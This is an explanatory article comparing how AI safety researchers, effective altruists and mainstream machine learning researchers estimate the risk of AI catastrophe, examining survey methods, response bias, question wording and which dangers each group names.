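# How AI safety researchers' views compare with those of effective altruists and mainstream machine learning researchers

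## Who are the three groups, and how have they been surveyed?

People who work on artificial intelligence disagree about how dangerous it could become, and their views vary by community. AI safety researchers work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Effective altruists (EAs) belong to a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, across causes such as global health, animal welfare and AI risk. Mainstream machine learning (ML) researchers publish on how to build and understand AI systems, whether or not they are interested in safety. Over the past decade, several organisations have surveyed these communities about how likely an AI catastrophe is, when machines will match people, and how fast development should go. Journalists and policymakers often quote the results as what "experts" think, but the figures differ partly because the surveys reached different experts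 and recruited them in different ways.

### Three groups with blurred edges

Within the safety field, alignment researchers do the technical work of trying to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Others study policy or test models for dangerous abilities. Safety researchers work at AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, at nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, and at universities. Much of their concern is about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future.

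Effective altruists are united more by the question of how to do the most good than by an agreed set of causes. Some give most weight to people and animals suffering now. Others favour longtermist causes, which appeal mainly because of their effect on the far future. Surveys of the movement usually list AI risk as a longtermist cause. An effective altruist may work full time on malaria and have no firm view about AI.

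"Mainstream ML researcher" is a looser label. It is based on how a survey found someone, usually through the author list of a leading conference such as NeurIPS or ICML, and not on what that person believes. An alignment researcher with a NeurIPS paper therefore counts as mainstream in a survey of NeurIPS authors. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025 by the group's Katja Grace to defend its survey methods, gives a rough upper limit on how often this happens. When AI Impacts asked ML authors in 2023 how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 10.3% chose the top answer, that the subject was a particular interest of theirs. Nearly everyone who works on existential risk from AI would presumably choose that answer, and so would some people who do not.

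The overlap between safety researchers and EAs is larger. Many safety researchers came to the subject through effective altruism, and the two communities read the same forums and share some funders. Surveys have classified people in this overlap in incompatible ways. AE Studio, a company that surveyed both communities in 2024, told EAs who did technical alignment work to fill in the alignment questionnaire instead. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) counts anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk as EA-affiliated, along with people who endorse the movement, identify with it or have had funding ties to it. It uses a wide definition on purpose, to get an upper bound on EA affiliation. As a result, a safety researcher with no interest in effective altruism would be an alignment researcher in AE Studio's survey but EA-affiliated in the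 panel.

Funding also links the groups. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, helped pay for the best-known survey of mainstream researchers and for the expert panel that Murphy and colleagues run. Grace responds to the suspicion that funders shape results by arguing that such surveys have been easy to fund, so the people running them have little reason to please any funder, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias in who replies.

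### How to read the numbers

Most of the commonly cited figures are medians (the middle answer) or means (the average), which can differ widely when people estimate probabilities. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), ML authors estimated the chance that human-level AI would turn out "extremely good" for humanity. The median was 10%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 23%. Estimates of catastrophe are skewed in the same way, so comparing one group's mean with another's median will exaggerate or hide the gap between them.

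To forecast a date, AI Impacts asks each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's answers, and averages the curves. It then publishes the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. That year may not match any individual researcher's forecast, although reports often call it the median researcher's forecast.

Surveys usually measure opinions, as opposed to forecasts, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" through neutral to "strongly agree". Analysts often convert the answers to scores from −2 to +2 and add or average them. This treats the step from "somewhat" to "strongly" as the same size as the step from neutral to "somewhat", which nobody has checked for these questions. A community in which everyone is indifferent and one split evenly between two committed camps would also both average zero, so it helps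 to check the spread of answers whenever the mean is near zero.

The response rate is the share of invited people who reply. A low rate biases a survey's results only if those who reply differ from those who do not, a problem known as non-response bias. This could easily affect a survey about the dangers of AI, because people interested in the subject may be more likely to reply. The response rate cannot be calculated for a questionnaire posted on a forum, because nobody knows how many people saw it.

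Question wording can matter more than any of this. AI Impacts asked some authors when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the answers should be close. But the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of every occupation being fully automatable by 2116. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) say they do not know why. They point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that people who got the occupations question had first considered the automation of specific jobs, such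 as truck driver and surgeon.

A subtler change in the question also moved the HLMI date. Respondents who were asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a date 17 years away. Others were asked for the probability of HLMI by certain fixed years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. Lay people's answers can shift even more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether they first saw examples of low-probability events.

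Even careful pollsters make mistakes with wording. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel that Murphy and colleagues describe, asked its members what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, then reported the average answers as the chance of each scenario. Readers objected that these are different quantities, and the institute changed its wording. A panellist who is certain that 30% will choose "slow" gives the same answer as one whose best guess is 30%, and neither has said how likely slow progress is.

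### Where the evidence comes from

No known survey has asked all three groups the same questions. Most of the evidence comes from four projects, which used different definitions and ran at different times. Each covered one or two of the groups, or a mixture.

| Survey | Date | Population | Number of respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AE Studio, alignment survey | Early 2024 | Technical alignment researchers who saw a forum post | About 125 | Unknown |
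| AE Studio, EA survey | Early 2024 | EAs outside technical alignment who saw a forum post | About 250 | Unknown |
| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | Invited leaders and thinkers on existential risk and AI safety | 59 published | Not reported |
| Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), Murphy and colleagues | Repeated since June 2025 | Computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists and policy specialists | 339 experts in the first three rounds | About 7% |

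Narrower polls fill some of the gaps. They include a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, Rethink Priorities' EA Survey of effective altruists, and Severin Field's survey of AI experts about AI safety concepts.

### Safety researchers and effective altruists

Of the four projects, only AE Studio's set out to compare two of the groups. AE Studio posted two questionnaires on LessWrong and the EA Forum, the two communities' main online forums, and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. The questionnaires took about fifteen minutes and had largely the same structure: background questions, standard personality and moral-values scales, and then statements about effective altruism or alignment that respondents rated by how much they agreed.

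Respondents first rated claims in the form "I think X", for instance that effective altruism is a force for good in the world, and later rated the same claims in the form "I think the community believes X". Comparing the two sets of answers shows whether people judge their own community's views correctly. AE Studio did the same with causes and research directions, which respondents scored from "very unpromising" to "very promising". If most members privately doubt a priority that they assume everyone else holds, the community may keep acting on it without anyone noticing that the doubt is widespread.

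Respondents predicted the whole community's views, but the "actual" views are only those of the people who filled in the form. If these respondents were not typical of EAs, their predictions could be accurate for the wider movement and still differ from the survey's averages. A gap between the predicted and actual views is therefore good evidence of misperception only to the extent that the sample resembles the movement.

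It is debatable how representative the respondents are. Recruiting through forums favours frequent readers, who already know the arguments well. One critic, who started the alignment questionnaire but gave up on it, expected respondents to be junior, less involved and often without full employment in the field, because senior people would not spend time on a form from a little-known company. AE Studio replied that about 80% of its alignment sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. It listed their employers, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Redwood Research and METR, and added that 18% of the sample were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation. It also noted that $40 for 15 minutes of a respondent's time works out to $160 an hour.

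That answers the objection that the alignment respondents were hobbyists, but it is a weaker answer to the objection that they were junior. Only about 40% of the alignment sample had been involved for two years or more, compared with about 65% of the EAs, and most of the alignment researchers were under 30. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one in the alignment sample and by about two to one among the EAs. Age or sex could therefore explain some of the difference between the groups' opinions. AE Studio found that its main results held under stricter rules about whom to include. This suggests that the results don't depend much on where it drew the line between its samples, but it doesn't show how people who never saw the posts would have answered.

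The Summit survey, by contrast, covered senior leaders in the field. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small, invitation-only meeting. Before the 2026 meeting, the organisers asked attendees to estimate existential risk, when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, broadly AI that can match people across most jobs), and where the field should put its resources. They published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to publication.

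Such a group almost inevitably over-represents people who think the risk is high, since someone who thinks it negligible is unlikely to build a career on reducing it. It tends to over-represent people who expect AGI soon as well, because the work is less urgent if AGI is distant. The organisers acknowledged that respondents were self-selected and that asking for consent to publish filtered them further. Critics argued that the invitations favoured one intellectual circle, which one critic guessed accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. Another said such a gathering might miss other groups, including campaigners for a pause and academic ML researchers. An organiser conceded that there was a selection effect at an event on existential risk, but maintained that attendees' views still varied widely.

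The survey was also criticised for its timing, because the organisers had circulated essays urging more attention to some of the risks on the questionnaire, and some attendees read them before answering. An organiser thought the effect was small, since many attendees had probably replied before the essays and the full agenda were out. The essays seem less likely to have affected the estimates of risk and dates than the answers on priorities, which were their subject. The Summit figures describe an influential part of the safety field and its EA neighbours, and they can't be generalised to typical alignment researchers or EAs.

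### Mainstream researchers and wider panels of experts

The main source on ML researchers at large is ESPAI, which AI Impacts first ran in 2016. For the 2023 round, it collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%. In a pilot, AI Impacts offered payment to one batch of about a thousand authors and nothing to another, and based on the difference between the two, it offered everyone $50. About 1,600 addresses failed, leaving 18,459, and 2,778 people answered at least one question.

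To cover more topics in a short questionnaire, AI Impacts showed most questions to a random fraction of respondents, so a result often comes from far fewer than 2,778 people. For example, 1,714 people answered on HLMI and 774 on the automation of all occupations. On average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and 95% of respondents reached the end, so some readers are wrong to take the smaller numbers as a sign that people skipped awkward questions.

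The 15% response rate has drawn more serious criticism. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who do not worry about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently from those who did. AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers were probably keener than others to take part, but says it limited this bias by writing to every author individually and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. The larger University College London survey had a response rate of 4%, according to AI Impacts.

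A better defence is that AI Impacts separately examined respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines, and who had no obvious cause to promote. Their median estimate of human extinction or a similar disaster was the same as the whole sample's, so worried enthusiasts do not produce that median. This does not reveal the views of the 85% who didn't respond, some of whom may have ignored the email because they find the whole subject silly.

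Other known imbalances are mostly modest. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and women about 66% as likely, although seniority made little difference to answers about extremely bad outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

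The survey's age is now a bigger problem. The answers date from October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace described the results as "coming soon", but they do not appear to have come out by December 2026. The newest published ESPAI figures are therefore three years old, and the field has changed a great deal since then.

LEAP's data are much more recent. The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same panel roughly once a month and pays experts $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. By the time the institute published *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026), it had run a tenth. The panel also includes about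 1,400 members of the US public and 60 superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term predictions.

LEAP's "experts" are a different population from ESPAI's, however. The institute wanted the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult, so it looked for highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, staff of major AI companies, and researchers at think tanks and policy institutes. Of the 339 experts in the first three rounds, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 were policy specialists. Each category carries a quarter of the weight in the headline figures, so half of what LEAP reports as expert opinion comes from economists and policy specialists, who are not ML researchers in the ordinary sense. Some of the policy specialists work at organisations close to the safety field, such as GovAI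 and the Future of Life Institute.

Participation was low here too, with 280 of the 4,013 people on the institute's lists taking part. People nominated by other invitees could also join. People with EA ties were much more likely to respond than others, making up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who replied. Staff of the top AI companies were less likely to respond, making up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who replied. Murphy and colleagues corrected for both imbalances by raking, a standard polling technique that weights the answers until the sample matches the invitation list on chosen traits, here including age, experience, education and EA affiliation. Weighting reduced the EA share to 12% and barely changed the aggregate results.

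Raking can only balance traits the pollster recorded. If the computer scientists who agree to spend 44 minutes a month (the median) forecasting AI take its prospects more seriously than colleagues of the same age and standing, weighting on age and standing won't reveal it. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between their four categories of expert, so on questions about the pace of progress, combining the categories is less of a problem than it might have been. Where the institute reports the computer scientists' answers separately, those are still the better ones to compare with safety researchers' answers.

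## How likely does each group think an AI catastrophe is?

In the 2023 ESPAI survey, at least half of the ML researchers put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly final at 5% or less. At the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, at least half of the safety leaders who answered put the chance of a similar outcome at 25% or more. Safety researchers are clearly more worried, but it is harder to say how much more, because the two surveys covered different causes and deadlines and took place more than two years apart.

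### Mainstream ML researchers

AI Impacts wrote three versions of ESPAI's extinction question and showed each respondent one at random. Respondents gave the probability they put on a named cause "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause varied, and one version ended with a deadline.

| Cause | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
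|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

In a broader question, AI Impacts asked all respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean was lower this time, at 9%. About 38% of respondents gave that outcome at least a 10% chance, and one in ten gave it at least 25%.

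AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* points out that a median of 5% does not mean that 5% of researchers expect disaster.

The mean can be three times the median. Suppose nine researchers answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 75%. The median is the fifth answer, 5%, and the mean is 16.2%, about half of which comes from the 75% answer. If the researcher who answered 75% had said 30%, the mean would have dropped to 11.2% and the median would not have changed. If the one who answered 5% had said 10%, the median would have doubled and the mean would have risen by about half a percentage point.

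Answers to the loss-of-control version of the question were only modestly higher than answers to the version that simply named AI advances, although the median was 10% for the first and 5% for the second. People favour round numbers, so the median tends to jump from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. In the loss-of-control version 51% did so, compared with 47% in the other.

The same split appeared in 2022, when far fewer people answered. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggested that the split might only reflect that different people got the two questions and the median was close to the dividing line. Chance is a weaker explanation for the 2023 results, because the means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, and they differed in the same direction in 2022.

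It is illogical to rate extinction from losing control of AI as likelier than extinction from AI advances in general, because losing control is only one of the ways those advances could cause extinction. People often judge an outcome more probable when a question describes how it could come about, and that may have happened here.

The result for the broader question is similarly odd. Its mean was well below the means for the extinction questions, even though "extremely bad" outcomes include extinction and assuming that HLMI will exist should raise the risk, if it affects it at all. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which probably led them to assign less to the worst one. Differences of a few points between surveys therefore mean little unless the wording is identical.

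### The dispute over the questions

Only 655 of ESPAI's 2,778 respondents answered the version with the 100-year deadline, and some critics concluded that hardly anyone had given a view on extinction. Katja Grace, replying for AI Impacts in October 2025, pointed out that 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions and 97% answered the broader question. The median answer to each of these four questions was 5% or 10%. The versions also support each other, since anyone who sees a 5% chance of disaster within 100 years must see at least a 5% chance of it ever happening.

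Grace is right about this. With 655 randomly chosen respondents, the standard error of the mean is less than one percentage point. Grace also calculated that the median would still have been 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least worried.

Other researchers object to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading them. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. In response to this kind of criticism, Grace says that half of the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned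 extinction.

That reply cannot cover people who refused to answer. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had declined. Twelve did, and two of them said one of their reasons was to prevent the consequences they expected such research to have. Twelve people are too few to show how common this attitude is. But if, for example, researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, a true share of 23% would appear in the survey as 47%. Bias that large would badly distort the headline figures, although a sizeable minority of researchers would still put the risk at 10% or more.

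Grace concedes that nobody knows what respondents had in mind. The question combines extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and some respondents' comments were about disasters other than extinction. Journalists who report the 5% as the risk of human extinction therefore claim more than the answers support.

Respondents might also say "5%" when they mean "very unlikely". Grace doubts this, because someone whose real estimate was one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. It would also be strange for 5% to mean almost no chance when so many others answered 10%, 20% or 50%.

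ML researchers did not become steadily more worried as AI improved, at least up to late 2023. The median probability they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. But Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, in which the median for the same outcome was 2% among 524 authors from NeurIPS and ICML.

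The median answer to the extinction questions was 9% among researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines, and 5% among those who had thought little about them. Thinking about the subject may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may think about it more, and ESPAI cannot distinguish between these explanations. The median was 10% among respondents who took their first degree in Asia, and 5% among those who took it in North America or Europe.

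### AI safety researchers

The Summit's organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 published answers had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The lowest was 5%, the same as the median ML researcher's answer, and the highest was 95%. The middle half fell between 14% and 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

The question did not mention AI, so the 25% is not strictly an estimate of AI risk. Respondents who feared nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would have included those risks. One attendee attributed most of their estimate to the wider effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. Still, AI was presumably the main concern for most of the group.

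Attendees also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. Two people who expected the same future could therefore have given very different answers.

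People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of risk, but the correlation between expected date and estimated risk was only −0.25, so timing explains about 6% of the variation in the estimates.

Safety researchers were already giving high estimates before ChatGPT existed. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. They worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, though a few had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied.

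Bensinger asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The median answer was 20% (mean about 30%) that this would happen because humanity had not done enough technical safety research, and 30% (mean about 40%) that it would happen because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them wanted.

This outcome is broader than extinction and vaguely defined. Bensinger would have included a future that lost a tenth of its potential value, while some readers took "drastically" to mean losing most of it. Answers also varied widely by employer. On the second question, respondents from MIRI gave a mean of 80% and those from OpenAI about 21%. Without MIRI's staff and the people who named no employer, the mean fell to 28% and the median to 26%.

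The results were less alarming than Bensinger had expected. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance that unsolved technical safety problems would permanently and drastically reduce the future's value. Of the 19 respondents in that group, 11 (58%) gave a probability above 10% on the survey's closest question.

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed a similar population at about the same time and got a much lower figure than Bensinger. People working on AI safety and governance gave a median of about 10% for an AI-related catastrophe, with answers ranging from 0.1% to 100%, according to Astral Codex Ten's blog post on the results, *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. The definition of catastrophe covered deliberate misuse of AI as well as accidents, which should have made the figure higher than Bensinger's.

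Two differences in method may help explain why Bensinger's 2021 survey put safety researchers' estimate at 30%, while the 2021 survey by Carlier and colleagues put it at 10%. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, but only 1 of 43 in the other. Bensinger also let people type any number, whereas Carlier and colleagues offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have suggested that low answers were normal.

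Individual researchers' public statements are much weaker evidence of what the group thinks. In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic warned that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, had backed the warning and now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

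*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects widely varying estimates of the chance of doom from AI. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10% to 25%, and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

These people chose to speak, journalists chose to quote them, and they do not all mean the same thing by "doom". Using any one person's estimate to represent a field would be like reporting only the 75% from the nine invented answers above. Hinton described such estimates, including his own, as gut feelings.

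### Forecasters and mixed panels of experts

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct by 2100, not counting disempowerment. Grace and colleagues quote median estimates of 0.38% for superforecasters, 2% for experts on nuclear and biological risks, 3% for AI experts and 4.75% for generalists who study existential risk.

The tournament is the closest thing to a direct comparison of safety-minded people and AI experts on the same question, and the two groups gave similar answers. The 95% confidence intervals were 0.5% to 10% for the AI experts and 1.9% to 14% for the existential-risk generalists, so the difference could easily be due to chance. However, there were only 15 generalists, and the AI experts were not typical ML researchers. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9%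 of the superforecasters, according to the full report as quoted by a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

The organisers paid participants to persuade one another as well as to forecast, but few changed their minds. Superforecasters and experts disagreed by more percentage points about AI than about nuclear weapons or pathogens. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so many experts may have found the exercise unrewarding.

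The tournament's researchers also ran the experiment in which changing the question lowered college graduates' estimates by nearly six orders of magnitude. A staff member at the institute, commenting on the announcement, expected a smaller effect among experts who had already thought the question through and superforecasters who were used to small probabilities. A critic replied that even a thousandfold drop would change the results greatly. As of October 2025, Grace knew of only one study that had found the effect, so it is unclear how much it applies to any of the expert figures.

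The most recent estimates come from LEAP's mixed panel of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers LEAP's ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, under each of two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

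| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Each of these figures from the median expert assumes either rapid or slow progress, so an overall estimate also needs the probability of each scenario. Someone who accepted both figures for 2100, and thought rapid progress had a 30% chance and slow progress 70%, would put the overall risk at 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%. If the same person thought rapid progress was 80% likely, the overall risk would be 8.4%. People who agree about how dangerous each scenario is can therefore disagree about the total risk because they expect AI to advance at different speeds.

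In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller accidents to prompt protective rules first.

Fewer people doubted that AI would cause smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had thought AI-caused extinction far less likely than the AI experts did. On these figures, superforecasters are sceptical of the worst outcomes but at least as inclined as the experts to expect serious harm from AI.

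### Effective altruists

No known survey has asked a representative sample of EAs how likely an AI catastrophe is. The only available figure comes from *quick polls on agi doom*, which a user posted on the EA Forum. Twelve people estimated the probability of a catastrophe with mass loss of life, and their median was 15%. The user had also advertised the polls on LessWrong and thought some of the answers came from there. Twelve volunteers interested in the topic cannot represent EAs as a whole, some of whom may work on malaria or animal welfare.

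In the same polls, 21 people said what they meant by doom, and about 80% of them did not include disempowerment. The Summit's organisers and AI Impacts did include it, so an EA who gave a low "probability of doom" in conversation might have given a much higher answer in either survey.

EAs' rankings of causes don't show how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Someone might put AI risk first while thinking a catastrophe only 1% likely, because the loss would be enormous and few people work on preventing it. Someone who thinks it 30% likely might still give to malaria charities because they doubt anyone knows how to reduce the danger. AE Studio asked EAs how promising they found each cause, and their answers combine the size of a risk with how much good extra money or effort could do.

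### Which figures can be compared

The main estimates differ in at least one of four respects: the outcome, its cause, the deadline and any condition attached.

| Survey and group | Outcome | Cause | Deadline | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023, ML authors | Extinction or severe disempowerment | AI advances | None | None | 5% |
| ESPAI 2023, ML authors | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Loss of control of AI | None | None | 10% |
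| ESPAI 2023, ML authors | Extinction or severe disempowerment | AI advances | Next 100 years | None | 5% |
| Summit 2026, safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Any | 2100 | None | 25% |
| Bensinger 2021, safety researchers | Future drastically worse than it could have been | AI not doing what deployers wanted | None | None | 30% |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | Extinction | AI | 2100 | None | 3% |
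| 2022 tournament, existential-risk generalists | Extinction | AI | 2100 | None | 4.75% |
| LEAP 2026, mixed experts | Death of over 10% of people within five years | AI | 2100 | Slow progress | 2% |
| LEAP 2026, mixed experts | Death of over 10% of people within five years | AI | 2100 | Rapid progress | 10% |
| EAs | No suitable survey | | | | |

The most comparable questions put to the safety field and ML researchers are the Summit's question and ESPAI's 100-year version, since the outcomes are nearly the same and both have a deadline. The safety leaders' median is 25%, five times the ML researchers' 5%. Their mean is 34%, 2.4 times the ML researchers' 14.4%. The ratio of means is smaller because a minority of ML researchers are as worried as the safety leaders, and their answers raise the ML mean but barely affect the median.

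ML researchers were also asked about a disaster happening by 2123, about 23 years later than the Summit's deadline, which should have raised their estimates. But the Summit's question included causes other than AI, which should have raised the safety leaders' estimates. In LEAP's rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. As a rough adjustment, applying that share to the Summit's 25% would put the risk from AI at about 17%, still more than three times the ML median. The surveys were also more than two years apart, which can't be adjusted for because nobody has published newer ESPAI results.

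A second pair of survey questions was asked closer together in time. Bensinger's question about AI systems not doing what their deployers wanted is close in meaning to ESPAI's question about losing control of AI, and neither had a deadline. AI Impacts first asked its question in the summer of 2022, about a year after Bensinger's survey. The 162 ML researchers who answered it gave a median of 10% and a mean of 20.5%, compared with 30% and about 40% for the safety researchers. Bensinger's question covered a broader outcome, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Even so, in both pairs the safety researchers' mean was about twice the ML researchers' mean or a little more, and their median was three to five times as high.

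LEAP's 10% should not be compared with the 5% and 25% figures, because LEAP and the Summit's survey count different events as catastrophes. If AI systems took permanent control of the world without killing many people, that would count in the Summit's survey but not in LEAP's. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed a billion people, and civilisation then recovered, that could count in LEAP's but not in the Summit's.

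## Which dangers from AI worry each group most?

ML researchers mostly worry about what people will do with AI. In a survey of thousands of them, the most common answer for single greatest worry was malicious use, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Only about 3% named existential risk, the safety field's main concern. That seems hard to reconcile with ESPAI, where the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, and researchers disagree about which kind of question surveys should use.

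### What ML researchers name unprompted

A team at University College London (UCL) ran the survey, described in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team listed everyone who had written at least one of 43,325 papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision or computational linguistics posted on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. It picked 99,516 of these 165,226 people at random and emailed them in June and July 2024, offering no payment. It analysed 4,260 responses.

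This population is broader than ESPAI's conference authors and includes engineers who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study AI. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and a quarter worked in the United States.

About 5% of the people invited to take the survey finished it, compared with about 13% for ESPAI. AI Impacts quotes a response rate of 4%, which includes only people whose answers the survey team analysed. The team itself reports 7.6%, which includes all 7,595 people who started the survey.

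In October 2025, after the team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), AI Impacts also complained that it was unclear how the team had chosen its population and that a fifth of the completed forms had apparently been left out. The 2026 paper addresses most of these complaints by describing the sampling and explaining that the team kept only completed forms from people who had ticked a consent box. But the team assumes there was some non-response bias and reports no attempt to measure it.

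The question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" drew 3,718 written answers. The team sorted them by hand into 51 categories and gave some answers two or three labels. These are the commonest categories, along with those closest to the safety field's concerns:

| Worry | Share of answers | What the category covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm by criminals or others |
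| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human workers |
| Public understanding | 5.4% | Non-experts misunderstanding AI |
| General societal impacts | 5.2% | Changes to relationships, norms and social structures |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control |
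| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | People losing agency or meaning through automation |

The low figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team divided answers into categories. A safety researcher's answer might have belonged in any of the last five rows. These rows add up to 12%, but some answers may have had more than one label, so between 4% and 12% of respondents named at least one of these worries. At 12%, the safety field's concerns would be about as common as malicious use.

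The other worries also add up to a larger share when grouped. O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. So even on the most generous count, ML researchers mentioned worries about how people use AI about twice as often as anything resembling the safety field's main worry.

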